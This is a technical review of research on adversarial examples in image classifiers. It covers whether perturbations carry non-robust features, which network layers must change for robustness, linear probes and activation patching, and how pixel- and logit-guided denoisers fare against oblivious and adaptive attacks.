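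Perturbations may also contain a little robust evidence. An attack that pushes an image towards "cat" may make a robust feature slightly more cat-like, but not by enough to change a robust network's decision. When the labels are random, the image's visible content does not correlate with them, so a new network can learn this slight trend. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove to be robust. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after training on the random version but only 6.8%, below chance, after training on the shifted version. The 23.5% is a lower limit, since more complex robust features could also leak. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the shifted version.

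Theoretical work gives another reason to treat the random version with caution. Suppose a two-class classifier is a single weighted sum with weights w, and an attack moves each image a distance ε along w, towards the image's new label. If a new classifier starts with all weights at zero, its first training step adds up all the images, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. With 50,000 images of length 14 and random labels, the original images mostly cancel, leaving a total of length √50,000 × 14, or about 3,100. The perturbations, once multiplied by their labels, all point in the direction of w, so with ε = 0.5 they add up to 50,000 × 0.5 = 25,000, about eight times as much. The new classifier therefore largely recovers the old one's weights, even though each perturbation is tiny compared with its image.

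Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) proved that networks with one hidden layer can also learn from perturbations. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, they assume that the training images are orthogonal to one another, and find that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a network to learn from. A second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops that assumption and covers any data distribution if the network is wide enough. The proof assumes two classes, a fixed last layer and new labels drawn at random.

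These theorems support the claim that perturbations contain information about the classes. But if the result holds for any distribution, it also holds for data without non-robust features, so the fact that a model can learn from random targets doesn't by itself show that such features exist. The shifted version is better evidence, because robust features in its images point consistently to the wrong class.

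Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations are needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 images it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unperturbed images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Wallace regards this and the relabelling experiments as cases of distillation, in which one network acquires what another has learned by training on its outputs.

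His experiment shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without any hidden patterns. An early network that confuses green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network can learn a useful association from that error. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that something similar happens in their experiments, but point out that a network can pass on useful features only if it has them. If the attack had exploited features that don't generalise, the new network would have learned features that don't generalise either.

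### Attacks without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained ten extra networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. At each step, his attack moved the image towards the target class for the attacked network while keeping the correct class for the other ten. This should remove any pattern that all the networks use as evidence. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the modified attack fooled its intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. The ordinary attack fooled the intended network 99.6% of the time and a newly trained one 52.1% of the time.

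Nakkiran then repeated the shifted version of the relabelling experiment. The table combines his results with those of Ilyas and colleagues. "True labels" is accuracy on ordinary test images, and "shifted labels" is how often the new network gave a test image the label that training images of the same visible class had carried.

| Source of the perturbations | Budget | True labels | Shifted labels |
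|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas, normal network | Length 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas, adversarially trained network | Length 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack | Length 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack | 8 per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, modified attack | Length 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, modified attack | 8 per pixel value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about ordinary images from the modified perturbations, so a perturbation can fool a network without containing features that generalise. In their reply, the authors argue that their new network generalised better from the perturbations than from the visible content, which would be surprising if the perturbations contained only a trace of useful information. The table shows that this held in their own experiment, but that the visible content had more influence with Nakkiran's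 budget of 8 per pixel value.

Nakkiran also built a dataset whose classes differ only in a robust feature. Each image is either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to reverse its prediction for nearly every test image. To fit a wrong label, the network has to classify nearly identical images differently, which requires a very high gain.

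Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept both results. They argue that removing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They add that the black and white images produce vulnerable networks only when some labels are wrong and the network overfits to them.

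### What kind of features they are

If networks use non-robust features, these could be dataset quirks unrelated to anything a person would recognise, or small parts of recognisable objects. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many are small parts, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call these features "entangled" with robust ones. A perturbation can add the texture without adding a nose, and the result looks like noise to a person.

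To test this, they trained networks on the random and shifted sets, which should teach only non-robust features, and tested them on robustified images, which should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the network trained on random targets should have scored at chance, and the one trained on shifted targets below it. On robustified CIFAR-10 images, the network trained on random targets scored 21–23%, but leakage could explain that. The network trained on shifted targets scored 11–14%, barely above the chance level of 10%. The results for nine-class ImageNet were clearer, at 24–31% and 22–24%, where chance is 11%. (These ranges leave out robustified images made with a non-robust network.)

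The test assumes that robustified images lack non-robust features. If some remain, a network could use them without any entanglement. Springer and colleagues also report a result that does not depend on this assumption. Attacks made against a slightly robust network were much better than attacks made against an ordinary one at making other networks choose a particular target class. The researchers infer that different networks share robust features more than non-robust ones.

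Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features are useful across different kinds of training. They compared supervised training, in which a network learns from labels, with three methods that use images alone: matching altered versions of a picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear probe to predict the labels and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on natural images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class collection, the lowest ratios were 0.67 and 0.13, although non-robust features reached 0.65 with supervised training.

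Similarly, attacks made for one supervised network worked well on supervised networks of other designs but poorly on a network of the same design trained without labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

That conclusion is compatible with the narrower claim that these features predict labels. A network trained to fill in missing patches gains little from a signal that contributes almost nothing to the picture, even if the signal predicts the class well. Each image in the non-robust set also still looks like its random starting image, so a method that ignores labels will mostly learn visible content unrelated to the assigned class. The findings do suggest that networks weight these faint signals heavily because training on labels rewards this, and that the signals would have much less influence under other kinds of training.

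### How often attacks use features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to classify individual attacks. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average their output probabilities. For each successful attack, they measure how far this average moves between the clean and the perturbed image, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two sets of probabilities. They then divide the result by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes.

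A score of 1 means that the perturbation affects the other copies as much as replacing the original image with a real member of the target class would. A score near 0 means that it has little effect on any network except the one under attack. Crawford and colleagues call low-scoring attacks "adversarial bugs" and the others feature-based, although they expect a continuous range between the two. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, along with the network's accuracy under attack.

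| Budget (0–255 scale) | Normal training: accuracy | Normal training: low scores | Adversarial training: accuracy | Adversarial training: low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Bugs are common at small budgets, and feature-based attacks become dominant as the budget grows. Crawford and colleagues infer that a bug often needs a smaller perturbation than a feature does, and that gradient attacks tend to use features when the budget is large enough. The low scores at a budget of 1 may have a simpler cause in some cases. Only about a third of the images changed label at that budget, and many of those were probably already close to the boundary between two classes. A small perturbation is enough to change the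 label of such an image, and the other copies' outputs may barely change because the perturbation is so small.

A separate test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues took images that had fooled a network and altered them with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in its training. The network still gave the attack's target label for 95.1% of images from an ordinary attack. For images from Nakkiran's modified attack, it did so only 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label 85.7% of the time. Perturbations that work on only one network therefore also tend to be fragile, whereas ordinary ones are about as stable as expected for a feature the network learned under these alterations.

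The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At a budget of 1, it reduced the share of low scores from 64.3% to 27.8%. Manipulating features still required an average change of about 3.3 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, whereas adversarial training raised this to about 13. Smoothing the network's response this way therefore seems to remove bugs but leave the non-robust features in place.

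The score can be misleading because it counts whatever the copies share as a feature of the data. Networks with the same design and training procedure could also share a weakness that they don't need for classifying ordinary images, such as Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures.

Crawford and colleagues also revisited the robustified images. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8, an adversarially trained network was still 61.6% accurate, but a network trained normally on robustified images was only 2.0% accurate. Li and colleagues had found a similar gap and concluded that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust. If the second network had failed because of bugs, most successful attacks on it should have had low scores, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10. The network therefore seems to have learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to lack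 them.

Crawford and colleagues explain this by how robust features are built. A robust feature, such as the shape of a dog, may consist of many smaller patterns that are each useful but brittle. An image that contains the whole shape also contains these patterns, so a network trained in the ordinary way can use the patterns alone. The researchers conclude that the features a network uses depend on both the dataset and how the network processes its input.

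### Consequences for locating the error

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case that is simple enough to solve exactly, in which both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the measurements vary independently within each class, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its average value for the class divided by its variance. In the example of cats and dogs, the faint pattern gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.004² = 625 and the brightness gets 0.15 / 0.2² = 3.75. The score for a typical cat is

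625 × 0.01 + 3.75 × 0.15 ≈ 6.8

and a positive score means "cat". After the attacker changes the pattern to −0.02, the score falls to about −11.9.

In this classifier, changing the pixel values by about 6% (if they are typically around 0.5) changes the score by 275%. If a deep network spread the weight of 625 over several layers, its displacement curve would show the steady growth that Liao and colleagues described as error amplification. Yet no layer would be faulty in the ordinary sense. The network would measure the pattern correctly and enlarge the result because the pattern is faint but very reliable. Ignoring the pattern would reduce accuracy on ordinary images from over 99% to 77%. In the same model, adversarial training treats every measurement as more variable than it is, which reduces the weight of the most reliable faint signals.

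For a network like this, the encoding and amplification accounts describe two parts of the same process. The perturbation changes a signal that the early layers pass on accurately, and the later layers amplify it because that is how the network uses it. Nakkiran's black and white images, by contrast, contain no faint signal worth amplifying. The high gain comes from fitting wrong labels, so lowering it would not reduce accuracy on correctly labelled images. A network trained on these images could still produce the same displacement curve as the first network.

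The relabelling experiments show that perturbations from standard attacks contain information that generalises to ordinary images, and Nakkiran's attack shows that a perturbation can succeed with almost no such information. How much each kind of perturbation contributes to the vulnerability of real networks is less certain, since this depends on the budget, the attack and the definition of a feature. None of these datasets shows which layers are responsible. The relabelling experiments record only images and final answers, and they train all the layers of each new network together. The robustified images are made using a hidden representation, but it comes from just before the final scores and depends on every layer below it. Retraining a few layers at a time is a more direct test.

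In the *Distill* discussion, Engstrom and colleagues compared the robustness of different layers. For each layer, they searched for the small perturbation that most changed its output, then divided that change by the typical distance between the outputs for two different images. By this measure, the first few layers of ordinary VGG-16 and AlexNet networks were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, while their later layers were not robust. This favours late amplification in these two networks, and it is stronger evidence than most displacement curves because the attack targeted each layer directly instead of the final output. However, it doesn't rule out a non-robust feature in the early layers. Two photographs usually differ greatly in visible content, so a faint pattern could reverse completely and still be a small change by comparison.

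## Which layers have to change for a network to become robust

Displacement is only a rough guide to which layers make a network vulnerable, and changing the layers is a more direct test. An experimenter retrains or replaces some layers, keeps the rest fixed, and computes new adversarial perturbations for the resulting network. New perturbations are needed because those made for the original network may fail on the modified one even if it is just as easy to fool.

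### Retraining part of a network

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, applied this test to two ResNets and two VGG networks. They divided each network into six modules, splitting it wherever it lowers the resolution of its representation. They trained the whole network either on clean images or adversarially, then reset some modules to random weights and retrained only those modules with the other method. In the main experiments, they retrained all the modules on one side of a single boundary and froze the rest, trying each boundary in turn.

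On CIFAR-10, adversarial training used a seven-step projected gradient descent attack with a maximum perturbation of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the final test used 200 steps. The table shows the results.

| First training of the whole network | Retrained part | Retraining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Early modules | Adversarial | Becomes robust |
| Ordinary | Late modules | Adversarial | Stays vulnerable |
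| Adversarial | Early modules | Ordinary | Loses its robustness |
| Adversarial | Late modules | Ordinary | Keeps its robustness |

The success of early retraining fits both accounts of the error, because early layers that suppress a deviation leave nothing for the later layers to amplify. The failure of late retraining is more informative, because if the early representation were nearly right and the later layers only amplified a small deviation, adversarial training of the later layers should have stopped the amplification. Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the failure, since the later modules hold most of a ResNet's parameters. Robust later layers also failed to protect a network with ordinary early layers. Retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

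Siddiqui and Breuel then moved the cut one layer at a time through a ResNet-18. The first layer brought the largest single gain, and robustness kept rising over the first seven layers before levelling off. They also tried every combination of modules, in case a mix of early and late ones worked better than a single cut, but median robustness still dropped whenever the early modules lacked adversarial training. Even resetting an early layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 to random weights tended to raise accuracy under attack, though resetting layers usually greatly reduces clean accuracy.

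### The harder case of ImageNet

From these results, Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining only the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness. Their own ImageNet experiment supports "necessary" but not "sufficient". Later modules mattered somewhat more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, than on CIFAR-10, which has smaller images. On the full ImageNet, where they tested only a ResNet-50, modules 2, 3 and 4 also played a major part (the numbering starts at 0, and only the final classifier comes after module 4).

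Retraining everything except the first two modules still gave poor robustness on ImageNet, which supports the claim that early layers are necessary, at least for this network and training method. But Siddiqui and Breuel acknowledge that the early modules were not sufficient. They would be sufficient if modules 2 to 4 counted as "early", but the word would then cover almost the whole network.

They suggest that the shift occurs because objects fill more of the picture, so the network has to combine information over a larger area, and because most of the parameters lie in the later modules. The distribution of parameters cannot be the whole explanation, because it is much the same in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where the early modules were enough. Those modules may not be enough for a task with 1,000 classes. The training also differed, so the shift may not come from the images alone. The ImageNet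 runs used a single-step attack and a budget of 4, and left clean images out of the adversarial retraining.

In ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a trained network to a new task, the best choice of parameters to update also depends on the task. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, compared seven ways of choosing them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small peripheral updates, such as changing only the bias terms, gave a much better than average trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On two datasets that are more complex, updating the attention layers worked better.

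A layer may also be too coarse a unit for deciding what has to change. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adapted a pretrained vision transformer, ViT-B, to CIFAR-10. They ranked individual parameters by the size of their gradients on adversarial images and found that the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total. Adversarially training a selected 3.6% of the network's parameters gave higher robust accuracy under each of four attacks than training all of them.

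To check that such parameters matter, Wang and colleagues set the top 5% to zero in a fully trained robust network. Accuracy under attack fell from 43.6% to 3.7%, whereas zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.5%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 29.8%, so these parameters matter for more than robustness. Accuracy under attack still fell proportionally further, from about half of clean accuracy to about an eighth. The parameters were selected without regard to layer, so this experiment does not locate the weakness at any particular depth. It does show that a network can become robust while nearly all its weights, in early and late layers, stay unchanged.

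### What changes in the early layers

Siddiqui and Breuel also recorded the filter responses of a ResNet-50 after each of four successive modules, sampling 100 positions from each of 1,000 images. They plotted the responses with t-SNE, which places positions with similar responses close together on a plane. In an ordinary network, the points from clean and attacked images already formed clearly different distributions after the first of these modules, and they hardly overlapped after the fourth. Adversarial training brought the two distributions close together at every stage.

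Siddiqui and Breuel infer that an attack on an ordinary network creates combinations of features that clean images do not produce. This is compatible with the relabelling experiments, in which perturbations contained real evidence for the target class, because an attack adds that evidence to a picture that still looks like something else, and the combination can be unusual even if each feature is ordinary. The plots are weaker evidence about the size of the early difference, because t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, although two other plotting methods gave consistent results. Comparing clean with attacked images also does not show how far random noise would have separated the points.

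The filters of robust networks suggest one way early layers suppress a perturbation. In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared the 3 × 3 filters of 71 publicly available robust networks with those of the same architectures after ordinary training. The first layer of an ordinary network has varied filters. In almost all the robust networks, many first-layer filters instead computed a weighted sum of a pixel's colour values, which the following ReLU can threshold.

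Suppose such a filter averages the three colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts 0.5. A dark pixel with an average of 0.3 gives −0.2, which ReLU sets to zero, and a perturbation of 0.03 cannot change that output. A bright pixel with an average of 0.7 gives 0.2, and the perturbation passes through in full. The layer therefore erases perturbations in some regions and leaves them in others. Gavrikov and Keuper saw the same pattern when they plotted the responses of these filters to clean and attacked pictures.

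Apart from the first layer, however, their comparison found the largest differences between robust and ordinary filters deep in the network. The evidence also comes mainly from the CIFAR datasets. The comparison left out the larger filters at the start of ImageNet networks, and the remaining filters in those networks differed little between robust and ordinary versions. Nor do the differences establish which layers have to change, because some of the deep changes may be adjustments to the new first layer.

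*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to the ordinary version. It finds that the shallow layers provide most of the robustness and later layers add little. The ordinary network's first block resembled the robust networks' third to sixth blocks more than their first. The paper interprets this to mean that robust networks detect edges and textures later than usual and use their first layers to keep out small perturbations.

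### Reusing and replacing the early layers

If robust early layers pass on little that an attacker can exploit, a network should stay robust even when its later layers train only on clean images. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), before the block-retraining experiments. They divided adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 17 blocks, reset the deepest ones and retrained those on clean images. Robustness rose slightly at first and did not fall when they retrained only the last few blocks, but it dropped suddenly as they included more.

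This test is demanding because clean training rewards the new layers for using any signal that predicts the label, including a non-robust one. The networks' continued robustness suggests that the frozen layers had already weakened such signals. This result does not show that the first few layers are enough, since most of the network stayed frozen in the successful cases.

Shafahi and colleagues also reused the frozen layers for new tasks, training only a new final layer, again on clean images. The table shows the results under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack.

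| Frozen layers from | New task | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, robust | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes, robust | Same classes | 8 | 65.0% | 25.2% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes, robust | Other classes | 8 | 58.5% | 15.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 90.5% | 0.0% |
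| ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 88.3% | 22.7% |

Some robustness carries over to a new task, but much of it is lost. Under the same attack at a budget of 8, direct adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 45.8% accuracy, against 17.7% with layers reused from CIFAR-100. Part of the loss occurs because the old features fit the new classes poorly. *CARTL* (2021) reports that fine-tuning the last few layers, instead of only the last one, raised both accuracy and robustness on the new task.

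In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the early layers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. The model's filters respond to stripes of different widths and orientations, with settings based on recordings from primates. The model also adds random noise to each response, with a variance that grows with the response. The rest of the network was a standard ResNet-50, which they trained on clean ImageNet pictures.

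The front end raised average accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 51.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 52.3% under attack and 62.4% on clean images. These attacks were very weak, with per-pixel budgets of 0.25 and 1 on the 0–255 scale and similarly small limits under two other measures. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a small network and the usual budget of 8. Accuracy under attack was 9.5% with the visual-cortex model, about the level of guessing, and 31.5% with adversarial training of a comparable network.

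The fixed filters do not explain most of the benefit at small budgets either. When Dapello and colleagues built the front end without noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 percentage points, to nearly that of the ordinary ResNet-50. Yet a network trained with noise kept more than half of its gain when they switched the noise off during the attack. The later layers must therefore have learned to respond less strongly to small disturbances, so the new front end works largely by changing the layers after it. Adding noise to an ordinary first block achieved less than half of the full improvement, so the filters also contributed.

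### Correct readouts inside a fooled network

The strongest evidence against the idea that early layers encode the image wrongly comes from Fort and Lakshminarayanan, who put linear probes at more than 50 layers of a ResNet-152. When an attack fooled the final output, most of the probes still classified the image correctly. The probability of the attacker's target class rose only in the last few layers, so when the network labelled a dog as a car, the probes in the middle layers still classified it as a dog.

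Fort and Lakshminarayanan then attacked individual probes. An attack on an early probe mainly fooled neighbouring probes and left the middle and late ones largely correct. Attacks on middle probes likewise had little effect on early or late ones. They call this "adversarial layer de-correlation". A perturbation strong enough to fool an early probe often failed to fool the final classifier, which suggests that early errors do not always grow on their way to the output.

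These results do not show that the early layers are robust, because an attack on the final output is not designed to fool the probes. When the probes were attacked directly, they failed completely.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan nevertheless tried to use the lack of correlation as a defence. Their network receives noisy copies of a picture at four resolutions and combines the predictions of classifiers at several layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each classifier's highest score from its other scores, so that no classifier can dominate just because its scores are large. It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class and uses the third-highest value across the classifiers. An attacker should therefore have to fool several layers at once. Without adversarial training, an ensemble of three such networks scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

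Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) that most of this apparent robustness came from weak testing. They trained networks with the released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset, adding one improvement to the attack at a time.

| Attack, budget 8 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
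| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made against a simple average of the classifiers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning of the steps and the loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The noise and the CrossMax rule made the loss jump sharply between neighbouring images, so its gradient no longer pointed towards successful perturbations. This is called gradient masking, and it makes an attack fail without making the network robust. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the attacker a smoother loss to work with, and the resulting perturbations also fooled the original defence.

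In the first version of this evaluation, some perturbations were up to 20 times larger than the budget allowed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified this error and argued that the defence kept some robustness against correctly limited attacks. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, in which the defence has slightly more than zero robustness, but far less than its designers had reported.

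The re-evaluation does not affect the observation about the probes, but it refutes the inference that an attacker cannot find one small perturbation that fools enough of them at once.

### Copying clean activations into an attacked run

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information that a probe can read. The experimenter runs a clean and an attacked image through the same network, copies part of a hidden representation from the clean run into the attacked run, and then runs the remaining layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends dividing the amount of output the patch recovers by the gap between the clean and attacked outputs. If the score for "dog" minus the score for "car" is 2.5 on the clean image, −1.5 on the attacked one and 0.5 after patching, the patch has recovered 2 of the 4 lost points, or 50%.

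*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies the method to a vision transformer that counts objects. Copying the object's middle-layer activation from a one-object picture into the run for a two-object picture changed the answer from 2 to 1, so the network was using that activation to count. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) describes the reverse operation for attacks, which copies selected channels from the attacked run into the clean run and measures the damage to the output.

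In a related experiment, Islam and colleagues neutralised the effects of an attack in chosen layers of a vision transformer. Doing so in the first layer alone restored high accuracy. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until they had treated every layer back to about the fourth of twelve. *DeepProv* (2025) also reports larger gains from repairing early layers than late ones, across several networks. On average, repairing a single layer achieved about 85% of the improvement from repairing all layers.

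As with block retraining, the failure of late repairs is more informative than the success of early ones, although some of that failure may come from deviations that bypass the repaired blocks through residual connections. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a copied activation may not fit its new surroundings and that several pathways may carry the same information. Patching also explains only the perturbation under study, whereas retraining followed by a new attack shows whether another perturbation would work instead.

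### How early and late layers share the error

The retraining and probe results are consistent if the early layers can be disturbed in many ways and the later layers determine which disturbances change the label. Suppose the early layers describe a picture with two numbers, p and q, which are both 1 for a typical dog and −1 for a typical car. An attacker can lower p and q by a total of 3, split between them in any way. The later layers compute 5p and label the picture "dog" if the result is positive.

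The attacker uses the whole perturbation budget on p, which falls from 1 to −2, and the output changes from 5 to −10. q stays at 1, so a probe that reads it still outputs "dog". If the attacker targets the probe instead, q falls to −2 and the probe fails, but p and the network's output remain correct. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found this pattern.

Retraining only the later layers cannot repair this network. If they learn to rely on q, the attacker lowers q, and if they learn to average p and q, the attacker lowers the sum from 2 to −1. Any other weighted sum of p and q fails in the same way. But if the early layers change so that the attacker can lower p and q by only 0.6 in total, p stays at 0.4 or above, and the original later layers still output at least 2. This matches the block-retraining results on CIFAR-10.

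In an intermediate case, both the early and later layers have to change. If better early layers reduce the attacker's total from 3 to 1.5, the attacker can still lower p to −0.5, and the old later layers output −2.5. Later layers that average p and q would now succeed, because p + q cannot fall below 0.5. The ImageNet results may reflect a case like this, in which the early modules can weaken the disturbance, but not enough for the existing later modules to handle it.

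## Cleaning the image before it enters the network

A defender can remove the perturbation from the image before classification instead of retraining layers. The cleaning is usually imperfect, and the perturbation that remains helps to distinguish the harmful part from the rest.

### A denoiser trained on pixels

The pixel-guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues is a U-net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and enlarges it again, with direct connections that carry fine detail across. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. Training minimises the absolute difference between the clean image x and the cleaned image x̂:

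L = ‖x − x̂‖

The training set contained 210,000 attacked versions of 30,000 ImageNet photographs, with budgets from 1 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. For comparison, Liao and colleagues trained an autoencoder that lacked the connections for fine detail and had to rebuild the whole picture from a compressed version. The table gives the pixel error (the average distance from the clean image) and the accuracy of Inception v3 on the resulting images. The attacks were computed against Inception v3 without the denoiser.

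| Denoiser | Clean: error | Clean: accuracy | Budget 4: error | Budget 4: accuracy | Budget 16: error | Budget 16: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.7% | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| U-net | 0.0150 | 75.3% | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |

At a budget of 16, the U-net reduced the pixel error by 62%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining error of 0.0164 was close to that of an attack with a budget of 4 and no denoising, which was enough to lower accuracy to 14.5%.

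The size of the pixel error did not determine accuracy, though. The U-net introduced an error of 0.0150 into clean images, which lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Almost the same error in images attacked at a budget of 16 left accuracy more than 60 points lower. At a budget of 4, the autoencoder doubled the pixel error and still raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%.

Liao and colleagues used this denoiser in their layer measurements, where the deviation it left in the input grew almost as large by the top layer as the full perturbation had. If the network amplified every direction equally, removing most of the deviation at the input would also remove most of it at the top. The U-net may have removed mainly the harmless part of the perturbation. The network's response may also level off once the attack has succeeded, which would fit the nearly equal accuracies at budgets of 4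 and 16.

### A denoiser trained on the classifier's scores

The logit-guided denoiser has the same U-net design but a different loss:

L = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖

Here f(x) denotes the logits Inception v3 computes for the image x. Training needs no labels and keeps the classifier's weights fixed. Gradients backpropagated through the classifier are used to adjust the denoiser so that its pixel changes bring the logits closer to those of the clean image.

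The next table compares the two denoisers with an adversarially trained Inception v3. The last column shows attacks made against a different network, Inception v4.

| Defence | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 16 | Budget 16, from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Logit-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
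| Adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

The new loss raised accuracy at a budget of 16 from 13.8% to 69.2%. Yet the logit-guided denoiser's images contained more pixel noise than the attacked images it was given. Their relative perturbation level started above that of the attacked images but was close to that of random noise by the final layer.

To see what each denoiser removed, Liao and colleagues plotted its correction against the true perturbation, pixel by pixel. The pixel-guided denoiser removed only part of the perturbation. The logit-guided one overcorrected on average, and its corrections were widely scattered. They conclude that the logit-guided denoiser partly removes the attack and partly adds a helpful perturbation.

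An image can become noisier and easier to classify at the same time. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a network has a gain of 50 in one direction and 0.5 in all others.

| Image | Deviation in the sensitive direction | Deviation elsewhere | Size at the input | Size at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.02 |
| After the pixel-guided denoiser | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 5.00 |
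| After the logit-guided denoiser | 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

Error along the sensitive direction contributes very little to a pixel loss, so minimizing that loss does little to make the denoiser correct it. The same error dominates a loss on the logits.

The logit-guided denoiser also protected a network that was not used to train it. On images attacked at a budget of 16, it raised a ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% achieved with a denoiser trained for that ResNet. It therefore did more than compensate for peculiarities of Inception v3's later layers. However, the attacks were not made for the ResNet alone, so those that fooled it probably relied on something the two networks share.

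### Attacks that include the denoiser

The attacks on Inception v3 in these tests were oblivious to the defence, despite the label "white-box". Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested the defence with an adaptive attack in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of only 4, and could make the classifier output any chosen class.

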